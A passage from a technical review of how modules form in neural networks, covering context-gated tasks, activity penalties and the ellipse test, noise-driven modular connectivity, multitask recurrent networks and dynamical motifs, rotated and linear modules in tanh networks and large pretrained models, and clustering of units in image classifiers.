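| | Blob images | Binary features | One-hot objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts | 2 | 2 | 3 to 5 |
| Stimulus input | Overlapping images | From one direction per feature to one per combination | Unrelated codes |
| Output | One number | 1 to 20 classifications | Many properties, some common to all contexts |
| Smallest initial weight scale | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁷ |
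| Units for a single context | Up to about 60% | From roughly 30% to none | None found |

The number of contexts may explain much of the disagreement. In the object task, Jarvis and colleagues found one module that was always on, and others that were each on in all contexts but one. With only two contexts, "all but one" means a single context, so the same rule predicts one group that is always on and one group for each context. These are the types of unit Flesch and colleagues found. No one has tested this explanation directly. The blob and binary-feature experiments counted specialized units only with two contexts, and the object experiments started at three.

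It also doesn't explain why silencing the always-on units in the blob task didn't reduce accuracy. If those units had learned the compromise (x + y)/2, the other units would only have to add (x − y)/2 in context A. Without the always-on units, only (x − y)/2 would remain, which has the wrong sign for about a quarter of the stimuli. The single-context units must therefore carry nearly the whole rule themselves.

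The size of the initial weights could explain this. When two contexts have unrelated rules, an always-on module grows √2 times as fast as a single-context one. If the weights start tiny, the single-context module falls far behind, as in the object task. But if the always-on module only needs to grow by a factor of 1,000, the single-context module grows by a factor of about 130 in the same time, and both can learn a substantial part of the task. Researchers have varied the initial weights in both two-context tasks, but have not made them as small as in the object task.

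The outputs differ too, and properties common to all contexts favour modules that are on in several contexts. With such properties, a two-context module in the earlier calculation initially grew about 1.73 times as fast as a single-context one, compared with 1.41 times when the rules are unrelated. Sharing therefore has an advantage even without common properties, but they increase it. Johnston and Fusi found that the number of outputs had little effect on explicit modules, but they did not include outputs whose rule stays the same in every context.

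Johnston and Fusi's experiments do not show that the one-hot code is responsible, because they tested a different change of input. The one-hot code looks high-dimensional because it makes all objects equally different, but their high-dimensional inputs also gave each pairing of stimulus and context its own direction, which made the task linear. The object network receives the context separately and still needs its gates. A closer test would be to shrink the blobs until each one lights a single pixel, which would turn the images into one-hot codes without changing the rules, the output or the number of contexts.

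## What and where: how the cost of activity separates units

The networks described so far were trained without a penalty on hidden-unit activity. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a penalty can make different units encode different variables, even in a task that a linear map could solve.

Their network receives a nine-by-nine-pixel image with one lit pixel. The image is divided into nine square regions, and the network must report which region contains the lit pixel ("where") and which of nine positions it occupies within that region ("what"), each as a number from 1 to 9. The network has 25 hidden ReLU units and two linear outputs. The loss is the sum of the squared errors of both outputs plus 0.01 times the sum of all squared weights and squared hidden activities.

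A linear map could solve this task because each pixel has its own input. In Johnston and Fusi's experiments, units for a single context disappeared with inputs of this kind. But here, when all 81 images were equally common, the hidden layer split into units that responded only to the region and units that responded only to the position. The result was the same with letter-like shapes in place of single pixels. In networks without the penalties and without the non-negative activity that a ReLU guarantees, each unit responded to both variables.

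### The bias that a mixed unit needs

In the object task, some groups of units learned faster than others, so modules formed even without a penalty. Dorrell and colleagues instead explain modules by considering which finished network has the lowest penalty, regardless of how it was trained.

Suppose a hidden unit carries a mixture of two variables, s₁ and s₂, which are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero. Its activity is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b. The alternative is a pair of pure units with activities w₁s₁ + b₁ and w₂s₂ + b₂. A negative sum would become zero and lose information, so each bias must be just large enough to cancel the lowest sum in the data:

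b = −min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂), b₁ = −min(w₁s₁), b₂ = −min(w₂s₂)

The mean squared activity of the mixed unit is w₁²⟨s₁²⟩ + w₂²⟨s₂²⟩ + b². For the pair, the first two terms are the same and the biases add b₁² + b₂². Mixing is therefore cheaper only if

b² < b₁² + b₂²

For example, suppose both variables run from −1 to 1 and both weights are 1. Each pure unit needs a bias of 1, so the right-hand side is 2. If the data include a case in which both variables are −1, the mixed unit needs a bias of 2. Its square, 4, is greater than 2, so separate units have the lower activity penalty. If s₁ + s₂ never falls below −1.2, the mixed unit needs a bias of only 1.2, whose square is 1.44, so it has the lower penalty. The penalties are equal when the lowest sum is −√2, or about −1.41.

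The penalty on weights is also needed, because without it the network could shrink its activity towards zero and compensate with huge output weights. But it doesn't favor either arrangement. If the strength of each variable in the hidden layer is fixed, the weight penalty is smallest when the variables occupy orthogonal directions. This is true both of two pure units and of two units that carry s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂.

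Unlike the earlier modules, these are groups of units whose activity follows the same variable. A shared gate does not identify them, because a unit with just enough bias is on for every input except those that bring its sum down to zero.

### The ellipse test

The example considers only one mixture and assumes uncorrelated variables. If s₁ and s₂ tend to be high together, their sum varies more, which adds 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ to the activity cost of the mixed unit. Dorrell and colleagues prove that separate units are optimal if every mixture has a higher activity cost than the pure units that could replace it. If even one mixture has a lower cost, the best network contains at least some mixed units.

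There are infinitely many mixtures, but one drawing covers them all. For two variables, let m₁ and m₂ be the distances from each variable's mean to its nearer extreme, and let c be their covariance. (The nearer extreme matters because a pure unit can carry either a variable or its negative, whichever needs less bias.) Now define

F = [[m₁², −c], [−c, m₂²]]

and draw the curve yᵀF⁻¹y = 1, centred on the mean of the data. This curve is usually an ellipse. Separate units are optimal if the ellipse fits inside the convex hull of the data, the outline that a rubber band would make around the points. If F has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the curve extends to infinity, no data can enclose it, and the best network mixes.

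In the example, m₁ and m₂ are 1 and c is 0, so the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the full square of possible values. Cutting all four corners equally keeps the means and the covariance at zero. If the cuts remove every point where s₁ + s₂ or s₁ − s₂ is beyond ±1.2, the cut edges are 0.85 from the centre, so they cross the circle and the units mix. With cuts at ±1.5, the edges are 1.06 from the centre, outside the circle, and the units stay separate.

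Correlation changes the shape of the ellipse but not its height or width. Suppose the data consist only of the four corners, with probability 0.4 for each corner where the variables agree and 0.1 for each where they disagree, so the covariance is 0.6. The ellipse reaches 1.26 towards the two rare corners and 0.63 towards the two common ones, but still fits inside the square. Separate units are therefore optimal even though the variables are strongly dependent. But the rare corners now matter more, because a smaller cut there would reach the ellipse.

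Statistical independence differs from independence of range. Two variables are statistically independent if knowing the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Their ranges are independent if each can take its extreme values at any value of the other, however rarely that happens. An earlier proof in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) required statistical independence. Dorrell and colleagues show that independent ranges are enough, and that some data with small gaps at the corners of the joint range also favour separate units.

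The ellipse test is exact for a linear autoencoder, which encodes and reconstructs its inputs using linear maps and biases. This requires non-negative hidden activity, perfect reconstruction and more hidden units than variables. The test works for any finite dataset, and its result doesn't depend on the strength of the weight penalty relative to the activity penalty. In one numerical check, removing a single data point changed the best network from separate to mixed units. Across many generated datasets, the test predicted which networks would have mixed units, while a measure of statistical dependence did not.

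The test also requires the inputs to encode the variables along orthogonal directions. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends it to inputs in which the directions overlap. The weight penalty then pushes the hidden layer toward overlapping directions too, so the ellipse depends on the overlap and on the strength of the penalty. This can make a network mix variables that it would otherwise separate, or the reverse.

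Perfect reconstruction is a strong assumption because it lets a corner affect whether the variables separate, even if that corner almost never occurs. Dorrell and colleagues illustrate this with the four corners of a square, one with a probability of 0.01 and the others with 0.33 each. When errors were penalized heavily, the network reconstructed all four points and kept the variables separate. When errors were penalized less, it reconstructed the rare point with some error and mixed the variables.

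### Gaps and correlations in ReLU networks

The what-and-where network isn't a linear autoencoder, so Dorrell and colleagues tested whether gaps in the data also matter more than correlations there. They arranged the 81 examples in a grid, with the region number along one axis and the position number along the other, and changed the data in three ways:

- They removed examples from one corner of the grid, where both numbers are at an extreme.
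- They removed examples along the diagonals, starting in the middle and working outwards.
- They duplicated examples along a diagonal, which correlates the two numbers but leaves every combination in the data.

Removing one example from a corner did not produce mixed units, but removing more did. Removing the diagonals produced no mixed units, even when the gaps extended to all four corners, because each corner lost only one example. The duplicates caused less mixing than corner cuts that made the two numbers just as dependent on each other.

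The ReLU network matches the theory only qualitatively. On a nine-by-nine grid, the ellipse test predicts separate units when the six examples nearest one corner are missing, but mixing when the nearest ten are missing. Units in the ReLU network seem to start mixing at smaller gaps than the test predicts.

The same pattern appeared in two nonlinear autoencoders. One reconstructed three numbers through six hidden units. The other reconstructed 12,288 images with six varying properties, and restricted each hidden unit to ten possible values instead of penalizing activity. In both, corner cuts mixed the variables far more than correlations or gaps in the middle did.

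Comparing these cases requires a measure that correlations don't distort. If region and position are correlated, a unit that follows only the region also carries some information about the position. Dorrell and colleagues therefore measured how much information each unit carries about one variable when all the others are known. This correction works only for variables that the experimenter has measured. In one simulation, a network tracked three objects with correlated positions, using separate units for each. When an analysis left out one object, that object's units appeared to mix the other two.

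Independence of range may also explain why two studies of grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced positions, had conflicting results. In one study, the cells encoded only position even when some places held rewards, while in the other their firing patterns shifted towards the rewards. Position and reward were correlated in both studies, but every combination of the two was possible only in the first. To test this explanation, Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks, which carry activity from one time step to the next, to output their position and their displacement from a reward. The rewards were in fixed places in some rooms and random places in others. Separate units encoded the two variables until every room had fixed rewards.

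### Units that switch off

The bias argument assumes that a unit stays on across a variable's whole range. ReLU units have another option, which a later correction to Whittington and colleagues' paper uses in a counterexample. Take two independent variables, spread evenly from −1 to 1, and define

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Four units can output the positive parts of u, −u, v and −v. Subtracting the second unit's output from the first's recovers u, and the other two give v in the same way. Every unit mixes both variables, but none needs a bias, because each switches off when its sum is negative. The four units' total mean squared activity is 2/3, half the 4/3 used by the best linear code with the same output-weight cost.

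Four pure units that output the positive parts of s₁, −s₁, s₂ and −s₂ would also use 2/3, so here the cost of activity favors neither mixing nor separating. *Convex Efficient Coding* reports that splitting a variable between two units in this way is optimal for variables with dense values but not for sparse ones, which are near zero most of the time.

The theorems therefore cannot explain why ReLU networks separate variables, and the evidence for ReLU networks is experimental. Whittington and colleagues trained networks with five hidden ReLU layers on mixtures of six independent variables, and units that each represented a single variable appeared in every layer. When they cubed the inputs, only the later layers separated the variables. In linear networks, they removed the non-negativity constraint, the activity penalty and the weight penalty one at a time, and each removal produced units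 that mixed variables.

### Noise that grows with activity

Noise inside the network can have much the same effect as a penalty. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with four inputs and four outputs. Each output was a different random nonlinear function of one input, and the inputs varied independently between −2 and 2. The networks had three fully connected hidden layers of 32 leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative sums by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero.

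During training, Qian and colleagues added random noise to each hidden unit's activity h, with variance σ²|h|^α. When α = 0, the noise has the same variance at any level of activity. When α = 1, its variance grows in proportion to activity, as in a Poisson process and roughly as in some real neurons. When α = 2, its standard deviation grows in proportion to activity.

They then looked for architectural modules by grouping the units in each layer according to their input weights. The connections formed four groups, one for each function, when α was 1 or 2, but not when it was 0. Stronger noise made the groups clearer but increased the error on new data, so the main experiments used a moderate σ of 0.1.

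To see why the exponent matters, suppose a unit has activity h and output weights w_k. The noise adds on average

σ²|h|^α Σ w_k²

to the squared error in the next layer. When α = 0, the activity drops out and what remains is an ordinary penalty on squared weights, which did not produce modules in this task. When α is 1 or 2, strong activity costs more if it passes through large weights. Qian and colleagues turned this expression into a penalty, called the weighted-activity penalty, by adding it up over all hidden units. Training with the penalty and no noise also produced four groups of connections.

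A simple calculation links this penalty to the bias argument. Suppose a network has to copy two independent variables, spread evenly from −1 to 1, using units that stay on. With α = 2 and σ left out, the total penalty is 8/3 for two pure units and 14/3 for two units that carry u and v, because each of the latter needs a bias of √2 instead of 1. In a linear network without biases, activity can be negative, and the penalty is 2/3 for both arrangements. This is consistent with a control experiment in which a linear network without biases did not form groups when trained with α = 2 noise to copy its four inputs.

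Penalizing activity alone also produced modules, but it left some units permanently inactive. The weighted penalty barely penalizes a unit whose output weights are near zero, so the unit can become active again. Dropout, which randomly sets units to zero during training, also led to modular connections. If it zeroes a unit of activity h with probability p, the variance of the change is proportional to p·h², so it grows with activity in the same way as α = 2 noise.

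The activation function also mattered. With the weighted-activity penalty, tanh and sigmoid units formed less modular connections than leaky ReLU units. Qian and colleagues attribute this to tanh and sigmoid leveling off when the summed input is high, which weakens the penalty's effect on the input weights. Tanh is also nearly linear when the summed input is small, and linear units formed no modules.

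When the task required mixing, the network confined it to one layer. In one version, the network had to combine two inputs before applying the nonlinear functions. The first layer of connections had three groups, and the later layers had four. In another, it had to combine two of the functions' outputs at the end, and only the final layer mixed them.

### Robustness and new combinations

A network that computes each output from one input should tolerate noise better than one in which irrelevant inputs cancel out, since noise can disturb the cancellation. To test this, Qian and colleagues trained networks without noise, using either the weighted-activity penalty or an ordinary weight penalty, and then added α = 2 noise. With enough training data, the networks with the weighted-activity penalty made smaller errors. This advantage appeared at about the same amount of training data as the modular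 connections did.

The amount of data needed for modules to form grew exponentially with the number of functions. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, the network needs examples that are close together in all the inputs, and such examples become rare as inputs are added. The penalty helps a network find a modular solution, but the network still needs a large dataset.

Qian and colleagues tested new combinations of inputs on networks they had wired as modules before training. Each of two inputs had its own block of units, and later layers combined the blocks' outputs. The networks learned a bell-shaped function of the two inputs from examples in which both had the same sign, and were then tested on examples with opposite signs. The modular networks usually did as well on the new combinations as on the old ones, while fully connected networks did much worse. A third design, with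 the same narrow middle layer as the modular networks but a shared first layer, also did much worse, so the narrow layer alone doesn't explain the advantage.

Even with modular wiring, the network in about two or three of 20 runs learned another function that fitted the training examples but was wrong for the new combinations. These experiments used only ordinary weight decay, so they don't show whether networks that become modular through noise or the weighted-activity penalty generalize equally well.

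## Recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks

In most of the networks described so far, activity passes once from input to output. A recurrent network also feeds the activity of its hidden units back into the same units at the next time step, so it can combine its current input with traces of earlier ones. Leaving out noise, the activity h changes according to

h(t + 1) = (1 − α) h(t) + α f(W_rec h(t) + W_in u(t) + b)

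where u is the input, f is the activation function, W_rec holds the weights between hidden units and b holds their biases. In the multitask networks below, α is 0.2, so each step keeps 80 percent of the previous activity.

### Twenty tasks in one network

In 2019, neuroscientists trained networks of 256 hidden units on 20 tasks, most of them modelled on experiments with monkeys. In the Go task, the network reports the direction of a stimulus, and in the Anti task it reports the opposite direction. In the decision tasks, it compares two stimuli and reports the direction of the stronger one. Other tasks add a delay or ask whether two stimuli match. Stimuli can come in two modalities, comparable to motion and colour, and in four of the decision tasks, two with a delay and two without, the network has to ignore one modality. One set of inputs identifies the current task, and another input signals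 when to respond.

Training mixed the tasks in random order. The loss did not reward hidden units for forming groups, unlike in recurrent networks trained with a penalty on long connections. The two tasks without a delay in which one modality was irrelevant had to appear five times as often as the others, because otherwise the networks averaged the two modalities and got about 75 percent of the answers right, much like the compromise rule in the blob task.

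### Grouping units by task variance

The main networks used softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive. No unit is ever completely off, so shared gates can't define the groups. The team instead measured how much a unit's activity varies with the stimulus during each task. The task variance of unit i in task A is

TV_i(A) = ⟨Var_j r_i(j, t)⟩_t

where r_i(j, t) is the unit's activity at time t for stimulus j, Var_j is the variance across stimuli and ⟨ ⟩_t is the average over time. For example, suppose a unit's activity is 0 for one stimulus and 2 for another in task A, but 3 for both in task B. Its task variance is 1 in task A and 0 in task B, although it is more active in task B. The measure also ignores which stimuli a unit prefers, so units tuned to opposite directions can belong to the same group.

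The team divided each unit's 20 task variances by the largest of them, then used k-means clustering to group units by the resulting values. They chose the number of groups by comparing each unit's average distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. This gave about 15 groups in one example network.

To compare two tasks, the team defined the fractional task variance:

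FTV_i(A, B) = (TV_i(A) − TV_i(B)) / (TV_i(A) + TV_i(B))

The measure is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A and −1 for a unit that varies only in task B. For the Anti task and a simple decision task, most units were close to 1 or −1, so the two tasks used largely separate units. For a simple decision task and a delayed one, the distribution was lopsided, with no unit used only for the simple task.

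### What silencing each group did

The team silenced one group at a time by setting its outgoing weights to zero. One group was specialized for the Anti tasks, another for decisions about the first modality, and a third for decisions about the second. The activity of a fourth group varied with the stimulus in both immediate and delayed decisions. The groups therefore correspond more to operations that several tasks share than to individual tasks.

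For the two undelayed tasks with an irrelevant modality, most units in one example network fell into three groups: one for each task and one that both tasks used equally. Silencing either task's own group made the network fail at that task but left its other tasks intact. Silencing the shared group impaired all the decision tasks. The two specialized groups select the relevant modality and pass it on to the shared group, which is critical for the decision. In the blob task, by contrast, accuracy did not depend on the units that were active in both contexts.

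Each specialized group also receives strong negative weights from the input that signals the other task. The blob task has the same gating mechanism, and in both cases it partly guarantees the double dissociation.

Measuring task variance requires a network with several tasks. *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (Tanner, Mansour L. et al., 2024) uses a method that also works for a network with only one, grouping units whose activities are more strongly correlated than chance would predict. In a network that compares two noisy stimuli, the method found four groups. Two followed the evidence for one answer or the other, and two followed the signal that controls when to respond. Replacing each unit's activity with its group's average gave a mean correlation of 0.71 with the original activity. This accounts for only about half of the variance, so group membership leaves out much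 of what individual units do.

### Groups that carry out reusable patterns of activity

Silencing a group shows which tasks depend on it, but not how it contributes. To find out how, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on 15 similar tasks. They divided each task into periods with constant input, such as stimulus, memory and response. Within a period, the same equation applies at every step, so they could search for fixed points, which are states of activity that the equation leaves unchanged. Activity moves towards some fixed points and away from others, and together they describe what the network does during that period.

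In one memory task, the network receives a stimulus indicating a direction and must output that direction after a delay in which the stimulus is absent. During the delay, the fixed points form a ring, and each position on the ring stands for one direction. Activity settles at the matching position and stays there. At first, the output weights transmit almost none of the differences between positions on the ring. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates in the space of activity so that these differences reach the output.

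The Anti version of the task uses the same ring. Driscoll and colleagues showed this by changing the task input from one version to the other in steps of 5 percent and tracking the fixed points. The ring moved smoothly, without breaking up. They call such a reusable pattern a dynamical motif. Networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared motifs, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing. The test is better at detecting shared motifs than at ruling them out, because a fixed point that jumps along one path between two inputs might still move smoothly along another.

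The motifs explain why silencing a group affects some tasks and not others. Driscoll and colleagues calculated task variance separately for each period, then silenced a group that varied most during delayed responses. The ring then failed to rotate towards the output, and performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. The fixed points of the earlier stimulus period hardly moved. Silencing a group for Anti stimuli likewise left the fixed points of the ordinary memory task almost unchanged. However, groups and motifs do not match exactly. In two of the six reported experiments, the researchers had to silence two neighbouring groups together, because the boundary between groups depends on an arbitrary threshold.

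A network can also reuse motifs to learn a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on a delayed Anti task and an ordinary memory task, then froze the weights and trained only those from a new task input. The networks learned the new task, Anti memory, about as quickly as networks that had already learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had not been trained on an Anti task learned it slowly and unreliably.

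### ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks

Choosing a different activation function can change the solution itself. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, trained networks of 100 hidden units with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. Half of the networks also had to obey Dale's law, under which all of a unit's outgoing weights have the same sign. Each network learned one of three tasks:

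- judging motion or colour, depending on a context cue
- deciding whether a number exceeds 0.5
- remembering a number and repeating it later

For each of the six designs, Tolmachev and Engel trained 100 networks per task and compared the best 50. They measured the paths of activity over time, the selectivity of single units and the arrangement of fixed points. On all three measures, tanh networks differed from ReLU and sigmoid networks. In the context task, the ReLU and sigmoid units spread along a few distinct directions of selectivity, while most tanh units formed one central cluster with a few outliers. Activity and selectivity differed even in untrained networks, and training amplified these differences. Fixed points were largely indistinguishable before training, so their differences come from training.

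To compare mechanisms, Tolmachev and Engel fitted a circuit of eight nodes to the activity and answers of the ten best networks of each design. The circuits reproduced 71 to 92 percent of the variance in activity, with the lowest percentage for ReLU networks without Dale's law. In the ReLU and sigmoid circuits, the context cue inhibits the nodes that receive the irrelevant feature. In the tanh circuits, the cue pushes these nodes to the top of the tanh curve, where further input has almost no effect, and pushes the relevant nodes to the bottom. The two sets of nodes cancel each other at the output until a relevant stimulus moves the nodes that receive it onto the steep part of the curve.

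Suppose the context cue shifts each node's sum by 3, up or down. In a tanh circuit, a stimulus of 2 then raises a relevant node's output by 0.23, from tanh(−3) to tanh(−1). It raises an irrelevant node's output by only 0.005, from tanh(3) to tanh(5), and a stronger stimulus adds almost nothing more. In a ReLU circuit, an irrelevant stimulus of 2 leaves its node off, but a stimulus of 4 overcomes the inhibition and gives an output of 1. In simulations, irrelevant stimuli stronger than any in training biased the choices of the ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of the tanh networks.

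ReLU and sigmoid networks were not always alike. In the two number tasks, sigmoid networks often differed from ReLU networks as much as from tanh networks.

### Modules that single units do not reveal

The 2019 team found few groups in tanh networks and suggested studying these networks through their overall activity instead. Saha and colleagues argue that this finding should not count as evidence against modularity, because the modules may be implicit, like those in the context tasks.

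Suppose a network uses a signal a for one task and a signal b for another, and two units carry (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Silencing either unit damages both signals. But removing the part of the activity along the direction (1, 1) eliminates a and leaves b intact, because the two modules are rotated by 45 degrees from the units.

Rotation can't separate two directions onto different coordinates unless they are at right angles. If a lies along (1, 0) and b along (0.8, 0.6), any rotation that isolates a on one coordinate leaves part of b there too. A general linear map can separate them because it can also stretch and skew the activity. Saha and colleagues therefore distinguish three levels of modularity, in which the modules consist of units, rotated directions or general linear directions. Each level includes the one before it.

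At each level, they look for modules in a recurrent network as follows:

1. Apply a matrix Q to the hidden activity and divide the resulting coordinates into a block for task A, a block for task B and a remainder.
2. Train Q, together with a linear output for each block, so that each block alone is enough to produce the answers for its task.
3. Discard these extra outputs and run the original network on new trials. At every time step, apply Q, set one block to zero and transform the activity back with Q⁻¹.
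4. Measure how much accuracy falls on each task.

The score for a double dissociation is

max(0, min(Δ_A, Δ_B) − max(δ_A, δ_B))

where Δ_A is the fall in accuracy on task A when its own block is removed, and δ_A is the fall on task A when the other block is removed. The score takes the weaker of the two intended effects and subtracts the worse of the two side effects.

In networks that judged motion or colour, for instance, average accuracy was 87.2 percent on both tasks. Removing the motion block reduced accuracy to 50.8 percent for motion and 83.6 percent for colour. Removing the colour block reduced it to 55.8 percent for colour and 84.6 percent for motion. The intended falls are therefore 0.364 and 0.314, and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026. The score is the smaller intended fall minus the larger side effect, 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Even a perfect dissociation in this task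 would score only about 0.37, because guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

For the main comparison, Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 of the cognitive tasks and tried to separate the Anti task from a simple decision task. By fractional task variance, 74 percent of softplus units specialized in one of the two tasks, compared with 30 percent of tanh units. The scores were:

| Activation function | Units | Rotated directions | General linear directions |
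|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

A score of zero means that silencing tanh units had side effects at least as large as the weaker intended effect, not that it had no effect. A search for a better assignment of tanh units raised the score only to 0.08. Rotation also improved the score in the softplus networks, so their units don't match the modules perfectly either. General linear directions scored slightly lower than rotation in the softplus networks, which must be due to an imperfect search, because every rotation is also a linear map.

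### Whether the search could invent modules

Saha and colleagues tested whether a linear map of 256 units, which contains 65,536 numbers, could produce a dissociation in any network. In ten tanh networks trained on the motion and colour task, the learned maps scored 0.261 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. In each network, the learned map scored higher than every control map.

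The search also failed, as it should, on pairs of tasks that share most of their computation. These pairs were a simple decision with a delayed decision, and a simple decision with one that has an irrelevant modality. For these pairs, the best linear score at any setting was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks.

Ablation is necessary because a network can encode a feature along a direction without depending on that direction. In the motion and colour networks, an older method finds the single direction that best predicts each feature from the activity. The motion direction accounted for 77 percent of the variance in motion strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The blocks that did produce a dissociation had about 15 dimensions each, and only general linear maps found them. Units and rotations scored near zero at every size tested.

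Removing the activity outside the modules reduced accuracy to about 72 percent on both motion and colour, so the modules don't account for all of the network's performance on either task. The evidence from the multitask networks covers only three of the 55 possible pairs of tasks. Only one of the three showed a clear dissociation, and none of the networks used ReLU.

### Pictures and sentences

Saha and colleagues also applied the three levels to large pretrained models. For image models, they used photographs redrawn in many artistic styles and looked for one block of coordinates for content and another for style. They found each image's 99 nearest neighbors according to each block, then divided the share of style-block neighbors with the same style as the image by the same share for the content block. A ratio of 1 means the blocks don't differ. In Swin-Base, an image model based on the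 transformer architecture, the ratio was 1.1 for blocks of units, 7.2 after rotation and 16.1 after a general linear map. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3.

Most other image models followed the same pattern, but ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, showed little separation of style at any level. With shuffled labels, the ratios stayed near 1. The method also correctly found no separation between the exact content of a picture of a digit and the digit's identity, because the content determines the identity.

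In GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, one block was for grammar and the other for meaning. The test was whether the sentence nearest to the original in the grammar block shared its structure, and whether the nearest in the meaning block was a paraphrase. When the blocks were made of individual units, neither had an advantage over the other. After a general linear map, the nearest sentence shared the original's structure about 18 times as often in the grammar block as in the meaning block, and it was a paraphrase nearly five times as often in the meaning block as in the grammar block.

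These results extend the contrast between units and directions to much larger networks, but they show only where information is located. Saha and colleagues did not remove the blocks to test which abilities the models would lose. A network may not depend on information that is easy to find in its activity, as the motion direction showed.

### Why non-negative activity lines modules up with units

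Driscoll and colleagues found that most units in networks with non-negative activity varied strongly in only a few task periods, while units in tanh networks varied in many. In both kinds of network, the same task periods resembled one another. They suggest that motifs that might interfere have to lie along orthogonal directions, and that non-negative activity, combined with a penalty on activity, favors directions that align with single units.

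Two patterns of activity are orthogonal if the products of their entries add up to zero. With tanh, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal although both use both units. If no entry can be negative, the products add up to zero only when each one is zero, so no unit can be active in both patterns. Orthogonal patterns then require separate units, which task variance can detect.

Units could avoid this by adding a constant to their activity. Two units might have the activities (1 + x, 1 + x) in one task and (1 + x, 1 − x) in another, where x lies between −1 and 1. The changes with x are orthogonal between the tasks, but in the second task the activities always add up to 2. The second task therefore produces a constant signal along the direction that the first task uses, and the network would have to cancel it.

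A test of single units that finds no modules rules out only modules that line up with the units. For example, as a control, the 2019 team randomly rotated the activity of their softplus networks. This preserved every angle and distance between activity patterns but clearly changed the distributions of fractional task variance.

But Tolmachev and Engel found different mechanisms in tanh and ReLU networks, so a tanh network isn't just a rotated ReLU network. Non-negative activity may not be enough to produce visible groups either. Among 256 network designs in the 2019 experiment, more than 80 percent of those with softplus or ReLU formed more than five groups. About 80 percent of those with tanh or max(0, tanh z) had only two, the minimum the method allowed. The function max(0, tanh z) is never negative, but it levels off at 1. Driscoll and colleagues also used it, yet they reported the more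 selective pattern for non-negative functions in general. Unlike the 2019 experiment, they penalized squared activity and analyzed each task period separately, but no one has shown which difference explains the disagreement.

The order of training also matters. When the 2019 team taught ReLU networks the tasks one after another and protected the weights that earlier tasks relied on, most units took part in both undelayed tasks with an irrelevant modality. Recordings from a monkey's prefrontal cortex during similar tasks showed a comparable mixture. Saha and colleagues examined only networks that had learned all their tasks together, so it remains open whether the sequentially trained ReLU networks, despite their mixed units, have modules along other directions.

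## Image classifiers: grouping units by what drives them or by what they affect

An image classifier has only one task, so researchers can't group its hidden units by task variance. They can instead group the units by what drives them or by what the units affect, and the two methods often produce different groups.

### Activation patterns as a code for the class

In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014), Srivastava, Masci and colleagues trained a network with three hidden ReLU layers on MNIST digits. For each of 10,000 test images, they recorded which of the 1,000 units in the last hidden layer were on. When they mapped the activation patterns so that similar ones lay close together, ten clusters appeared, one for each digit. The same layer of an untrained network showed no such structure.

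They then tested how well the patterns identify a digit without the units' outputs. They labelled each test image by looking up the images with the most similar patterns. In one ReLU network, this produced 158 errors, compared with 161 for the network's own answers. The patterns were less informative on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. The networks for this test used maxout units, which pass on the largest of several sums. The error rate was 43.6 percent using the patterns, 37.5 percent using the units' outputs and 34.5 percent for the network itself.

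Some of this information could be present without any training. If a unit has no bias and random, normally distributed weights, the probability that it is on for one of two images and off for the other is the angle between the images divided by 180 degrees. Similar images therefore get similar gate patterns even in an untrained network, which may explain why Srivastava and colleagues saw some structure in the first layer of one. Because they compared trained and untrained layers only by eye, we can't tell how many of the correct labels depended on training.

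Each digit can have its own pattern without having its own module. Four groups of units can be on or off in 16 combinations, which is enough to give each of the ten digits a different pattern, even if every group is on for several digits. To find the groups, we have to compare units rather than images.

### Upstream and downstream similarity

Lange, Rolnick and Kording do this in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They calculate the similarity of every pair of units in a layer, using two upstream measures, which depend on how inputs drive the units, and two downstream measures, which depend on how the units affect the output:

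- **Covariance (upstream):** how strongly the two units' activities vary together across images, ignoring the sign.
- **Input sensitivity (upstream):** whether changing the same pixels changes both units. For each image, this is the dot product of the two units' gradients with respect to the pixels.
- **Output sensitivity (downstream):** whether changing either unit changes the same outputs, calculated from the gradients of the outputs with respect to the units.
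- **Loss curvature (downstream):** how much a change in one unit's activity alters the other's effect on the loss. This is the second derivative ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ, where L is the loss and h is a unit's activity.

They average each measure over the images. Each measure also has a normalized version, which divides the similarity Sᵢⱼ by √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ) so that every unit has a similarity of 1 with itself.

The four-unit network used earlier to introduce gates shows how much the choice matters. The table gives the normalized similarity of unit 1 to each of the others.

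| Pair | Gates | Covariance | Input sensitivity | Output sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units 1 and 2 | Always the same | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Units 1 and 3 | Always opposite | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Units 1 and 4 | The same for half the inputs | 0 | 0 | 1 |

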